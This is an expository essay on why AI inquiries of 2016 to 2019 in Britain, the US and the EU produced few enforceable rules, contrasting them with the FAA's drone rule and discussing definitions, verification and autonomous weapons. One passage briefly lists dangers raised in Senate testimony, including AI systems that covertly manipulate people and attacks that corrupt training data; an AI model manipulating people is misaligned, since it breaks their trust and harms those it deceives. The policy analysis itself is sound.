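# Why early inquiries into AI could not specify rules, and what later made specific rules possible

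## What a rule must specify, and what AI looked like in 2016

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject for legislators in 2016. Over the next few years, committees in Britain, the United States and the European Union asked researchers, companies and campaigners how governments should regulate it. Most of the experts recommended research funding, new advisory bodies and agreed ethical principles, and few offered a rule that an inspector could have enforced. By 2025 there were laws that specified amounts of computation, listed documents that AI companies had to write, and set deadlines for reporting accidents. One explanation is that researchers had by then found ways to describe and measure AI systems that a lawyer could put into a statute. Another is that legislators had become more willing to act. To judge between these explanations, we need some idea of what a specific rule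 contains and what AI was like when the inquiries began.

A legislative inquiry is an investigation by a parliamentary committee, or a hearing in the US Congress, that takes written and oral evidence from witnesses. In the British Parliament, a select committee picks a subject, invites written submissions, questions some witnesses in person and publishes a report with recommendations. By convention the government replies, but it can reject the recommendations. In a congressional hearing, witnesses submit prepared statements and answer questions, and the committee need not recommend anything. The European Parliament can pass a resolution asking the European Commission to propose a law, since in most fields only the Commission can propose one. A recommendation becomes law only when someone drafts it as a bill and the legislature passes it. Even then, the statute often leaves the details to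 an agency.

Regulation of small drones in the United States took that last route, and the Federal Aviation Administration's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) gives the dates. The agency had been trying to fit drones into the national airspace since 2008. In 2012 Congress ordered the Secretary of Transportation to determine whether the least risky drone flights could be safe and, if so, set requirements for them. The agency published a draft in February 2015, received more than 4,600 comments, and issued the final text in June 2016. Congress had defined a small drone, and the agency worked out the operating limits.

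### Five questions

Anyone who wants to enforce a rule has to be able to answer five questions about it:

1. Whom does the rule cover? This is its scope.
2. What must those people or companies do, or not do? This is the duty.
3. How can anyone tell whether they have done it? This is verification, a word that also applies to checking whether a system works as it should.
4. Who does the checking?
5. What happens to those who fail?

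*Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012), an essay by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, gives a similar list. It divides every regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and consequences. The essay has no separate component for checking. AI rules need one because a legislature can require systems to be "fair", name a regulator and set a fine, and still leave that regulator with no way to tell a fair system from an unfair one.

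Two of Coglianese's distinctions help with AI law. The first is between kinds of command. A command can prescribe means (install ventilation) or ends (keep a contaminant in the air below some concentration). It can also require a company to disclose information or to write its own internal rules for dealing with a problem, and this last kind leaves the company the most freedom. The second distinction is between the target of a rule and whatever triggers it. A limit on pollution from any single smokestack still binds the whole factory. Similarly, a law about AI may bind a company because of one system it has built.

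### The small-drone rule

The final drone rule, known as Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016. Six weeks later, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, used it as a worked example in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House's main report on AI that year. The report examined how regulators could adapt old rules to products that contain AI. Part 107 permitted widespread non-recreational drone flights for the first time, within firm limits.

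The limits below come from the original version of the code, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017). A pilot can check the weight limit with a scale. For the other limits, the agency suggested methods in its guidance to pilots, *AC 107-2* (2016), some of them very simple.

| Limit | How a pilot can check it |
| --- | --- |
| Under 55 pounds at takeoff, including anything attached | Weigh the drone with its load |
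| No higher than 400 feet above the ground, except close to a structure | Read a satellite positioning device or altimeter and subtract the height of the ground; or pace off 400 feet beforehand, to learn how large the drone looks at that distance |
| No faster than 100 miles per hour | Read the speed from a positioning device; time the drone between two fixed points; or rely on a speed limiter |
| No flights at night | Look up sunrise and sunset in the tables of *The Air Almanac* |
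| Always within sight | Watch the drone with the naked eye or ordinary glasses; binoculars are for brief use only |

The pilot does most of the checking, before and during the flight. The Federal Aviation Administration can demand to see the pilot's certificate and records, and can inspect or test the drone. Within 10 days the pilot must report any accident that causes serious injury, loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. A pilot who falsifies a record can lose the certificate or pay a civil penalty. So all five questions have answers, although the system relies heavily on pilots telling the truth.

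Some of the answers are less precise than the table suggests and depend on judgement. The Federal Aviation Administration declined to say for how many seconds a pilot may lose sight of a drone, because any figure would allow some dangerous lapses or forbid some harmless ones. Part 107 also bans "careless or reckless" flying, and it permits flights from a moving car only over "sparsely populated" areas, a phrase that aviation regulations do not define. When the agency explained the final rule, it pointed to a court that had counted twenty people on ten acres as sparse.

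People disagreed about how high drones should be allowed to fly, but they understood the danger (a collision) and could measure the height. The 2015 draft set the ceiling at 500 feet because most crewed aircraft fly higher. Boeing and Google supported 500. Crop-dusting pilots, who work close to the ground and had reported near misses, wanted 400, and an association of helicopter pilots wanted 200. A group that cleans up oil spills asked for 1,000. The Federal Aviation Administration settled on 400, which left a 100-foot margin in case a drone pilot lost control or misjudged the height. That figure also matched the agency's advice for model aircraft and was close to the practice of Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. The agency rejected lower ceilings because crewed aircraft are much rarer below 400 feet, so a lower limit would restrict drone users a good deal for little extra safety.

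The limits apply to the outward behaviour of an aircraft with a responsible human in charge, so the agency did not need to understand the software on board. A drone could follow a programmed route on autopilot as long as the pilot could change its course or order it to land at any moment. The National Science and Technology Council noted that the agency had not yet announced a clear path to a rule for flight with no human in control.

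The Council's report sets no limits for AI in general comparable to 55 pounds or 400 feet. On regulation, it advised agencies to recruit technical experts, exchange staff with universities and other bodies, and collect better safety data on cars and drones. Most people who answered the White House's public consultation opposed broad regulation of AI. But a regulator who had wanted a general AI rule would have struggled to answer the first of the five questions, because practitioners had no agreed definition of AI and the Council doubted that anyone could define its boundaries clearly. People tended to regard a problem as one for AI until somebody solved it, and then as routine data processing.

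### AI in 2016

AI in 2016 was narrow. Each system did one kind of task, such as labelling photographs, recognising speech, translating text, targeting advertisements or playing a particular game. Some systems had improved quickly. In a well-known image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people by one measure. But engineers had to develop methods more or less afresh for each application. No company sold a general-purpose model, meaning an AI model that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The National Science and Technology Council shared the private sector's consensus that AI as capable as a person across all mental tasks was at least decades away.

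Most of the recent progress had come from machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from data instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The Council's example was a company that wants to spot fraudulent attempts to log in to its website. The company gathers a large number of past attempts and labels each one, in hindsight, as fraudulent or honest. It then splits the records into a training set, from which the system will learn, and a test set, which the company holds back.

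Next the company chooses a model, which is a mathematical structure that can express many possible decision rules, depending on the values of its adjustable numbers, called parameters. Parameters are usually compared to knobs on a box, and a model in 2016 might have had hundreds of millions of them. The company also writes a formula that scores each set of parameter values on how well it matches the training set and often on how simple the rule is. Training is the search for the values with the best score. The company then runs the model on the test set to find out whether it also works on cases that weren't used in training.

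The arithmetic a model requires is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Suppose the login model takes 100 facts about each attempt (the hour, the country, the number of wrong passwords and so on), multiplies each by its own parameter and adds up the results. That is 100 multiplications and 99 additions, or about 200 FLOP for one prediction. Training repeats this calculation for every example, usually many times over, and needs further operations to work out how to adjust each parameter. The total is the model's training compute, which some later laws use to define whom they cover.

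A trained model is hard to explain because, although its developer can print out every parameter, there are too many for anyone to work out the model's reasons by reading them. The National Science and Technology Council contrasted this with human decisions, which are opaque because people cannot always put into words why a choice felt right. Good average scores also did not rule out strange failures. Researchers could make images that looked like random noise to a person but that an image model confidently labelled as a particular object.

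A test set is therefore a weaker check than an altimeter. It gives a fair estimate of how a model performs on cases like those in the set, but very little information about rare ones. For cars and aircraft, the fatal cases are the rare ones. American roads saw about one death for every 100 million miles of driving. A fleet of automated cars as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5 percent chance of covering 300 million miles without a death (e⁻³, if deaths occur independently at a constant rate). So a developer's cars would have to cover roughly that distance without a death for the developer to be 95 percent confident that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. The car industry also lacked commercial aviation's system for sharing reports of near misses, so developers had less evidence to start from.

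### The Collingridge dilemma

To prevent harm from a technology, people must know about the harm while they can still change the technology. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this knowledge usually comes too late. One version of his argument, reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political reason: people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and those who gain from it resist attempts to control it.

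AI in 2016 fits the early half of the dilemma fairly well. Few products were entrenched, and a legislature could still have shaped the field easily, but nobody knew which systems would matter or how they would go wrong. Some harms were already known, though, such as those from biased data in policing and sentencing. People can also test a technology before it spreads, as they do when they crash-test a car before anyone buys it. But no comparable test existed for most of the harms that worried people about AI in 2016.

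Collingridge did not think the dilemma was a reason to give up. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complained that many writers cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his argument, which is largely about remedies. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open and to manage how entrenched a technology becomes. He also favoured what he called corrigibility, which meant choosing paths on which people can find and correct their mistakes.

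Because drones were changing quickly, Part 107 let pilots apply for waivers from most of its limits if they could show that a flight would be safe. The FAA also planned to relax the limits themselves as evidence came in, and it did relax some of them. In 2021 it began to allow certain flights over people, according to *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens. The section once headed "Daylight operation" is titled "Operation at night" in *14 CFR Part 107 Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022), from the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code. But in August 2026 most commercial pilots still needed an individual waiver to fly a drone out of sight, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. The FAA had proposed a separate rule for such flights, Part 108, a year earlier. The final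 version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

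## What witnesses told the inquiries of 2016 to 2019

In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI because the government had been unable to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee invited submissions on four subjects. Three were economic: jobs and skills, whether Britain was making the most of the technology, and research funding. Only the fourth, on social, legal and ethical issues, gave witnesses an obvious opening to propose rules, which partly explains why so much of the advice concerned money and training.

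### The House of Commons

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses over two days. On the first day, transcribed in *Oral evidence* (2016), the chair, Nicola Blackwood, asked several times for practical advice. When she asked what the government could best do to support the field, Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, replied, "One word: test." He wanted trials in safe places, with the ground rules settled beforehand. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, thought AI would probably need standards and regulation as it developed. He pointed to civil aviation, where people trust aircraft partly because a regulator oversees them and accidents are investigated. Nick Jennings, from a Royal Society working group, suggested as a model Baroness Warnock's examination of the ethics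 of IVF in the early 1980s, which was followed by the creation of a regulator for fertility treatment.

Blackwood then turned to Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He told her that AI researchers, across several surveys, gave even odds of human-level AI arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance of it in the 2020s. She asked what questions legislators and regulators should consider now. He replied that it was too early to answer the long-term questions definitively, and that legislators should not try. But when they made rules for the products of the next few years, they should ask whether they would still want those rules if the systems became far more powerful. He said that such arrangements tend to last and that other countries might copy them.

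This was sensible advice about drafting, but it left the content of the rules open, as did his answers to more specific questions. One MP asked how much autonomy the law should permit. Cotton-Barratt said that nobody could settle this yet. It depended partly on what was safe with current technology. Self-driving cars, for example, were becoming reasonable to allow, but would not have been ten years earlier. It also depended on how much people would want to delegate even to a very capable system. He suggested, as a possible principle, that a human should be meaningfully involved in any sufficiently important decision. Another MP asked who should draw up the rules on keeping patients' data private. Cotton-Barratt wanted rules that industry and the National Health Service had signed up to and that the public was happy with, but he did not know the best process for producing them. He specialised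 in long-term risk, not medical records, so his answer is weak evidence about what anybody else knew.

Business witnesses appeared on the second day, 28 June, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Dave Coplin of Microsoft asked the government for a "safety net" covering privacy, bias and accountability for algorithms. He thought the people who write algorithms should be accountable for them, but he offered no mechanism and proposed that industry, government, campaign groups and consumers work one out together. Mike Wilson of ABB Robotics, which sells industrial robots, said manufacturers were confused about how to safely use a new generation of robots that work alongside people, because the standards had not kept up. He favoured rules for one technology at a time.

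The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's final report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), quotes the government's innovation agency, Innovate UK, on a "genuine request" from researchers and companies for a legal and ethical framework they could plan around. The trade association techUK also called governance frameworks vital, but warned that over-regulation at that stage could stall or stifle innovation. Buckingham similarly argued that regulators should watch the trials of driverless cars, learn what the problems were, and then apply the appropriate rules.

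The committee largely agreed with the people who wanted to wait. It concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but that scrutiny of the ethical and legal issues should begin at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would establish principles for developing and using AI and advise the government on any regulation that proved necessary. Its members would include engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, along with representatives of industry, campaign groups and the public.

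None of the committee's eight numbered conclusions and recommendations would have obliged a company that makes AI to do anything. Two concern skills, and two concern leadership of the robotics industry. Ministers had promised a robotics leadership council in March 2015 and then dropped it, and the committee told them to set it up without further delay. The AI commission never came into being in the form the MPs proposed. By June 2018 the government was setting up three other bodies: an Office for AI, an AI Council drawn from industry, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

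### The White House and the US Senate

The White House's main report on AI is dated 12 October 2016, the same day as the Commons report. Over the summer, officials had held five public workshops and published a request for information, which drew 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies, according to Felten and Lyons (2016), two of the officials who ran the exercise. The consensus among respondents was against broad regulation, but these were people and organisations who had chosen to respond, so their views can't be taken as those of experts or the public in general. They thought the goals and structure of existing regulation were sound, and that each agency should adapt its own rules as AI entered the products it already oversaw. Car safety rules, for example, could change to allow for self-driving cars without a new system of law.

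The National Science and Technology Council ended its report with 23 recommendations, most of them about research, data, staff and monitoring. Three came near to rules:

- The Department of Transportation should go on developing its regulations for automated cars and drones.
- Federal agencies that use AI in consequential decisions about individuals should take "extra care" to ensure that the systems work and are fair, relying on evidence.
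- Federal agencies that give grants to state and local governments for such systems should review the terms of the grants. The systems should produce results in a sufficiently transparent way, and there should be evidence that they are effective and fair.

The recommendation on grants had the most practical force, because it applied to governments that buy AI with federal money, and an agency can withhold that money from a city that breaks the terms. But the Council did not say what evidence would show that a system was fair, or how transparent it had to be. An official drafting the grant terms would have had to invent both tests. The Council also wanted companies to keep the government informed about their progress, including whether they expected to reach important milestones soon, but it did not suggest that the law should require this.

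Seven weeks later, on 30 November 2016, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Its chair, Ted Cruz, believed it was the first congressional hearing on AI, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) had described it that way. The four witnesses were all computer scientists or technologists: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

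The senators did not press them for rules either. Cruz worried that China or Russia might overtake the United States, and asked whether Elon Musk was right to fear that AI researchers were "summoning the demon". The witnesses saw no imminent threat, and Moore called the systems of the day "idiot savants", but they all thought it was time to start considering the dangers. According to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016), the members of the subcommittee seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation, and the recommendation they heard most often was federal funding for basic research. The association is not neutral on that point, since it represents computing researchers and Moore sat on its government affairs committee, but the written statements support its account.

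Moore's (2016) *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* dealt mainly with what he called the talent war. He estimated that one computer science graduate with expert training in AI added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line, so universities were struggling to keep their professors. He suggested multi-year "star grants" for the top 100 researchers. He also warned that without progress on regulation, AI would stagnate or American inventions would take root abroad. He called for "smart regulations", regulatory experiments and test beds, mainly to clear the way for products, but he did not describe any particular regulation.

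Horvitz, in *Senate Testimony Eric Horvitz*, listed many dangers, including unsafe behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, biased data in bail decisions, covert manipulation, and attacks that corrupt a system's training data. His six recommendations were much milder, and covered research funding, access to government datasets, ethical guidelines, privacy and job training. He thought formal industry standards might make sense later, "as experience with AI broadens", provided they did not impede innovation. He also said developers might need agreed practices for testing new systems, running trials and reporting the results. Several later laws deal with these matters, but in 2016 Horvitz presented them as good practice for the profession.

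### Brockman's request for measurement

Greg Brockman was co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a non-profit research company. Like the other witnesses, he wanted more research money. The federal government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related work in 2015. Brockman cited Jason Furman, the president's chief economic adviser, who thought the best level of spending on basic research in general was two to four times the actual level. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he also asked the government to create or support public measurements of what AI could do, which was an unusual request at the time.

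Brockman argued first that without objective measures, neither officials nor the public could tell real progress from hype, since people had thought for decades that advanced AI was close. He also believed the field was moving towards general systems, which would combine many abilities and improvise when they ran into trouble. A single test may be enough to judge a narrow system, but general systems would need new kinds of test. Brockman thought fixed datasets were a poor way to judge a system that acts in the world, because it changes its surroundings as it acts.

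He gave two examples of what a good test could do. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a 150-mile desert race for self-driving cars, and the best car covered seven miles. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a harder urban contest. His other example was ImageNet, an image-recognition contest launched in 2010 by Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators at Stanford. It was too hard for the systems of the day until 2012, when a team won with a neural network, a kind of machine-learning model. That win set off the boom that had brought the witnesses to the Senate.

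Both examples are about speeding AI up, as Brockman openly acknowledged. He said that contests direct researchers to particular problems, and he expected the results to benefit American industry. But he also wanted the government to monitor the whole field, forecast its progress and tell companies which aspects it needed to understand. Companies could then supply the "telemetry needed to calibrate policy responses". To turn this into a rule, someone would still have had to choose a duty and the score at which it applied. But of the four witnesses, Brockman came closest to identifying something that a regulator would need and did not have.

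Congress continued to hold hearings. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019) is the printed record of a December 2017 hearing on machine learning. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence: With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018) is the record of another, which two House subcommittees held in June 2018. Brockman testified again, alongside Li, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon, and Tim Persons, the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, according to the charter the House committee issued beforehand. Both this hearing and the one in November 2016 had a witness from OpenAI and another from Carnegie Mellon's computer science faculty. Neither panel included a regulator or a witness invited as a lawyer. People asked about their own field tend to recommend more work in it, so some of the vagueness about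 law may reflect whom the committees invited.

### What the lists of 2016 contained

Four of the 2016 documents explicitly list recommendations: the Commons report, the White House report, and the statements by Brockman and Horvitz. The lists have 43 items in total. Some would fit in more than one row of the table below, and the Commons list mixes findings with recommendations, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

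| Type of recommendation | Commons committee | White House | Brockman | Horvitz | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skills, education and jobs | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Measurement, monitoring and scrutiny | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Research and technical investment | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| New bodies and national leadership | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Diplomacy, cybersecurity and weapons policy | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
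| Access to data | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wider use of AI, especially in government | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Regulation, or conditions on public bodies | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ethical guidelines and privacy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

None of the 43 recommendations sets a binding duty for companies that develop AI. The three in the row on regulation all come from the White House and cover transport rules, agencies' own decisions and grant terms. The first is for a regulator to continue its work, and the other two concern governments' own use of AI.

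The total of zero may partly reflect the reports' audiences. The White House wrote its report largely for federal agencies, and the MPs wrote theirs for ministers, so neither was a likely place for a draft law. The Senate witnesses, however, were speaking to legislators and could have asked for one. They came closest on privacy. Horvitz wrote that policy frameworks must protect privacy without limiting innovation, but he proposed that governments encourage techniques for analysing data without revealing who is in it.

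### The House of Lords

In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. Its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), appeared the following April. Some witnesses had wanted regulation at once, but the committee decided that regulation specific to AI was "not appropriate at this stage", and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors, as long as they had enough money and power. It also proposed five ethical principles to provide clarity in the short term, which could underpin regulation later if necessary.

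Many of the committee's other recommendations resembled those of 2016. It wanted a growth fund for small AI companies, more visas for skilled workers, money for retraining, and ethics in the school curriculum. It asked the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, to clarify who is liable when an AI system causes harm, because there was no consensus on whether existing law was adequate. It also wanted funding bodies to require grant applicants to show they had considered how others might misuse their research. Like the White House's grant terms, this would have attached a condition to public money instead of creating a general duty.

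The committee recommended that industry set up a voluntary scheme to tell consumers when companies used AI to make significant or sensitive decisions about them. In the same recommendation, it described AdChoices, an earlier industry scheme, as largely ineffective and told companies to learn from it. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy replied in June 2018 with its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018). Ministers pointed out that the new Data Protection Act already gave people rights to learn about certain automated decisions and to challenge them. Beyond that, each business would decide whether and how to tell its customers.

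The Lords were firmer about explanations, however, than anyone in the lists of 2016. They distinguished technical transparency, meaning that experts can see how a system works, from explainability, meaning that the system can give reasons for its decisions. They accepted that full technical transparency was difficult and perhaps impossible for some kinds of AI, but still thought that regulators in certain safety-critical fields must have the power to require more transparent systems, even if those systems were less accurate. They considered it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. If a neural network could not do this, its developers might have to delay deploying it until they found another solution.

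The Lords' position is close to a strict, binding duty. It would keep any system with a substantial impact on an individual's life out of use until the system could give a satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The condition is weak because the Lords did not say who would judge an explanation satisfactory, or how anyone could check that it matched what the system had computed. They recommended that the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation write guidance on intelligibility with the Alan Turing Institute and standards bodies, and that developers adopt it.

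The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy agreed that transparency mattered, but replied that too much emphasis on it could deter the development of AI, and that it could be prohibitively difficult in cases such as deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Some of the best-performing systems relied on deep learning, so a strict reading of the Lords' condition would have kept them out of medicine, lending and other important uses. Ministers said they had to weigh transparency against the benefits of using AI. The explanation rule failed partly because it was hard to satisfy and partly because the government did not want to give up those benefits to enforce it.

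### Definite requests and what became of them

Richard Moyes made the most definite request for a new rule in the Commons inquiry. He ran Article 36, a small organisation that campaigns against unacceptable harm from weapons, and he appeared beside Cotton-Barratt on the first day. The Ministry of Defence had said that British weapons would always be under "human control". Moyes wanted this changed to "meaningful human control", and he used a series of cases to explain why. In the first, a person picks out one object and the weapon strikes it. In the next, the person specifies a type of object and an area, and the weapon strikes any object of that type it finds there. In the last, the weapon carries a broad list of target types and roams over a wide area for a long time. A human launches the weapon in every case, but in the last one the commander cannot predict where it will strike.

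Moyes connected this to a problem in the law of war. Commanders must make certain judgements about each attack, including whether the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. If a single weapon can move through several towns destroying vehicles one after another, the whole operation might count as one attack, and the commander would make one judgement to cover many strikes without knowing the circumstances of each. So Moyes asked for new international rules requiring a person to specify the target, which could be a group of objects but had to have boundaries. He named the forum, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members were already discussing the subject in Geneva.

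Tania Mathias, one of the MPs, asked whether autonomous weapons might reduce friendly fire and civilian deaths. Moyes accepted that sensors and computers could make strikes more accurate, and he had no objection to a weapon that steered itself to a target a person had chosen. He also acknowledged that "meaningful" was a placeholder, meant to make governments debate how much control they wanted. His proposal was therefore much clearer about who should choose the target than about how large a target could be.

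The British government had already taken the opposite position. In November 2015 it told the convention's members that it was not convinced of the value of new guidelines or legislation, and that existing humanitarian law was the right framework. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee set out both views in its report and made no recommendation on weapons. The US government complained that "meaningful human control" was undefined, but it had a specific procedure of its own. The National Science and Technology Council noted that since 2012 the Department of Defense had required senior officials to approve any weapon that could select and attack targets with lethal force by itself, once before formal development and again before fielding. In Geneva, governments set up the formal expert group that Moyes had hoped for, and it first met in November 2017. By the end of 2019 it had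 agreed on guiding principles but not on a binding rule.

A proposal on driverless cars was much more successful. The Law Society had told the Commons inquiry that a crash could raise hard questions about whether the manufacturer, the software developer or the owner was liable. If these questions were left to the courts, judges would develop the law only after someone had been harmed. In July 2016 the government proposed to extend compulsory motor insurance to cover motorists who had handed full control to the car. The courts would then use the existing law of negligence and product liability to decide who was ultimately responsible. Parliament passed a version of this in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurance rule relied on vehicles that the law could identify and on insurance that drivers already had to have, and it did not require anyone to explain how the car's software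 made its decisions.

In 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee noted that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee was examining the law on robots. In February 2017 the full Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation, including a register of advanced robots and compulsory insurance for the damage they might cause. These would have been binding duties, like those of car owners, who already register and insure their cars. But the resolution also asked the Commission to propose a definition of the robots in question, so it was still undecided which robots the duties would cover. The Commission did not have to agree, and over the next two years it proposed neither measure. Instead it appointed a group of experts on AI, who published voluntary ethics guidelines in April 2019.

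## Why the witnesses could not be specific

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 people. Many of them had firm views on whether to regulate AI, but the committee noted that few gave it "any clear sense" of what a particular regulation might be. There are at least four possible reasons: AI was hard to define, systems that learn were hard to check, nobody had much data on progress or harm, and many of the witnesses did not want new rules.

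### Defining AI

Witnesses gave the Lords committee dozens of definitions of AI, but the committee concluded that none was widely accepted. For its report it used the government's definition, which covers technologies that can perform "tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence", such as recognising speech and translating languages. The committee added that AI systems can usually learn or adapt. This definition is workable for a report but would be too broad for a statute. The committee's examples of everyday AI include email sorting, film recommendations and the software that estimates when a driver will arrive. A law with that scope would impose the same duties on these as on a driverless car.

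Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, looked for a better definition of AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) but did not find one. He found that most definitions compare machines with people, and so rely on human traits that are themselves hard to define. One popular approach defined AI systems as systems that pursue goals. But if a goal is just an end that someone can state precisely, even a simple stamping machine has one. Another approach defined AI as software that acts rationally, by picking the action with the best expected result. This would cover chess programs, which are harmless, and miss erratic programs, which may be dangerous because nobody can predict them. Scherer settled for defining AI as machines that perform tasks which would require intelligence if a person did them, and admitted that this was circular.

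Other experts concluded that AI was the wrong thing to regulate. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which began in December 2014, publishes periodic assessments of the field. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes the study's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), which covered eight areas of urban life. The report's panel thought that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because AI is not any one thing and its risks differ greatly from one area to another. Nick Jennings had told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee much the same in May 2016. He wanted rules for uses and not for the underlying principles, because a driverless car is far more dangerous than a phone that recognises speech, though the two may share some technology. Jerry Fishenden,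 a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, warned the Lords that companies might escape a law on "AI" by no longer calling their products AI. This would work only if the law relied on the label to identify AI, but nobody had offered a better test.

Narrowing the subject did not always help. When the Lords looked at autonomous weapons, witnesses disagreed about whether any existed. Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales thought the Israeli Harpy drone was one, because it could loiter over an area and decide which target to attack. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, replied that the Harpy was a fairly simple computational system. He also said arms manufacturers played up the autonomy of their products in marketing and played it down at the United Nations.

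Governments also disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon. The United States included any weapon that, once activated, could select and engage targets without further human intervention. Britain's Ministry of Defence required that the system be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The Harpy, as Wilby described it, would meet the American definition and almost certainly fail the British one. The ministry had promised that Britain would not develop fully autonomous weapons, but under its own definition the promise ruled out very little. The Lords compared the British definition with those of seven other countries and the Holy See, found that it was clearly different, and asked the government to change it within eight months. The trouble over definitions was therefore partly political, because a government could choose the one that constrained it least.

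Scherer drafted a detailed scheme without a definition of AI, so the lack of one can't fully explain why the witnesses weren't specific. Under his proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act, a new agency would define AI, subject to the legislature's approval, and update the definition periodically. The agency would also certify systems as safe. A developer seeking a certificate would hand over the complete source code and its test results, and the agency would then run its own tests. Anyone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence, while anyone hurt by an uncertified one could recover full damages, without proving fault, from any company that had developed, distributed, sold or operated it. Scherer also suggested that the rules for testing might exclude systems "above a certain threshold of computational power", years before any such threshold entered law.

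He specified who would check systems and what would happen to companies that stayed outside his scheme. But he left the agency to write the standards a system had to meet, on matters such as the risk of physical harm and "goal alignment" (roughly, whether the system pursues what people want). Nobody in 2016 knew how to measure goal alignment. When an MP asked how to design it into a system, Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that researchers were still working out what to study.

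### Checking a system that learns

On the first day of the Commons inquiry, the MP Jim Dowd asked how anyone could ensure that a system which learns and adapts was learning what its makers intended. Jennings contrasted such systems with software that stays the same after release, which engineers can often prove things about. For example, engineers can write the rule that a lift must never move with its doors open as a logical statement, then prove that no sequence of button presses will make the control program violate it. Computer scientists call this a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as the lift answering every call. Jennings said that checks for both were largely feasible for static systems, if the developer was willing to invest in them. For adaptive systems, he said, this was "an area of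 science that we do not really know how to do", at least in any general form.

Machine-learning systems are hard to verify for two main reasons. First, a proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do. Nobody can write one for a task such as recognising a pedestrian, which is why engineers use machine learning for it. Second, if a system keeps learning after its release, any check applies to a version that may no longer exist. Innovate UK told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that there were "no clear paths" for checking autonomous systems whose behaviour changes over time. David Lane, a professor at Heriot-Watt University, said that traditional methods of software verification could not extend to them.

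Dowd asked whether there should be standards for such checks and who should devise them. Rob Buckingham replied that there should, and that they would come through existing routes, generally public bodies. But a standards body cannot standardise a test that has not been invented, and Stephen Muggleton, a professor at Imperial College London, thought the field still had to develop one. He wanted a method for finding exactly where a system had gone wrong, so that its developers could retrain it.

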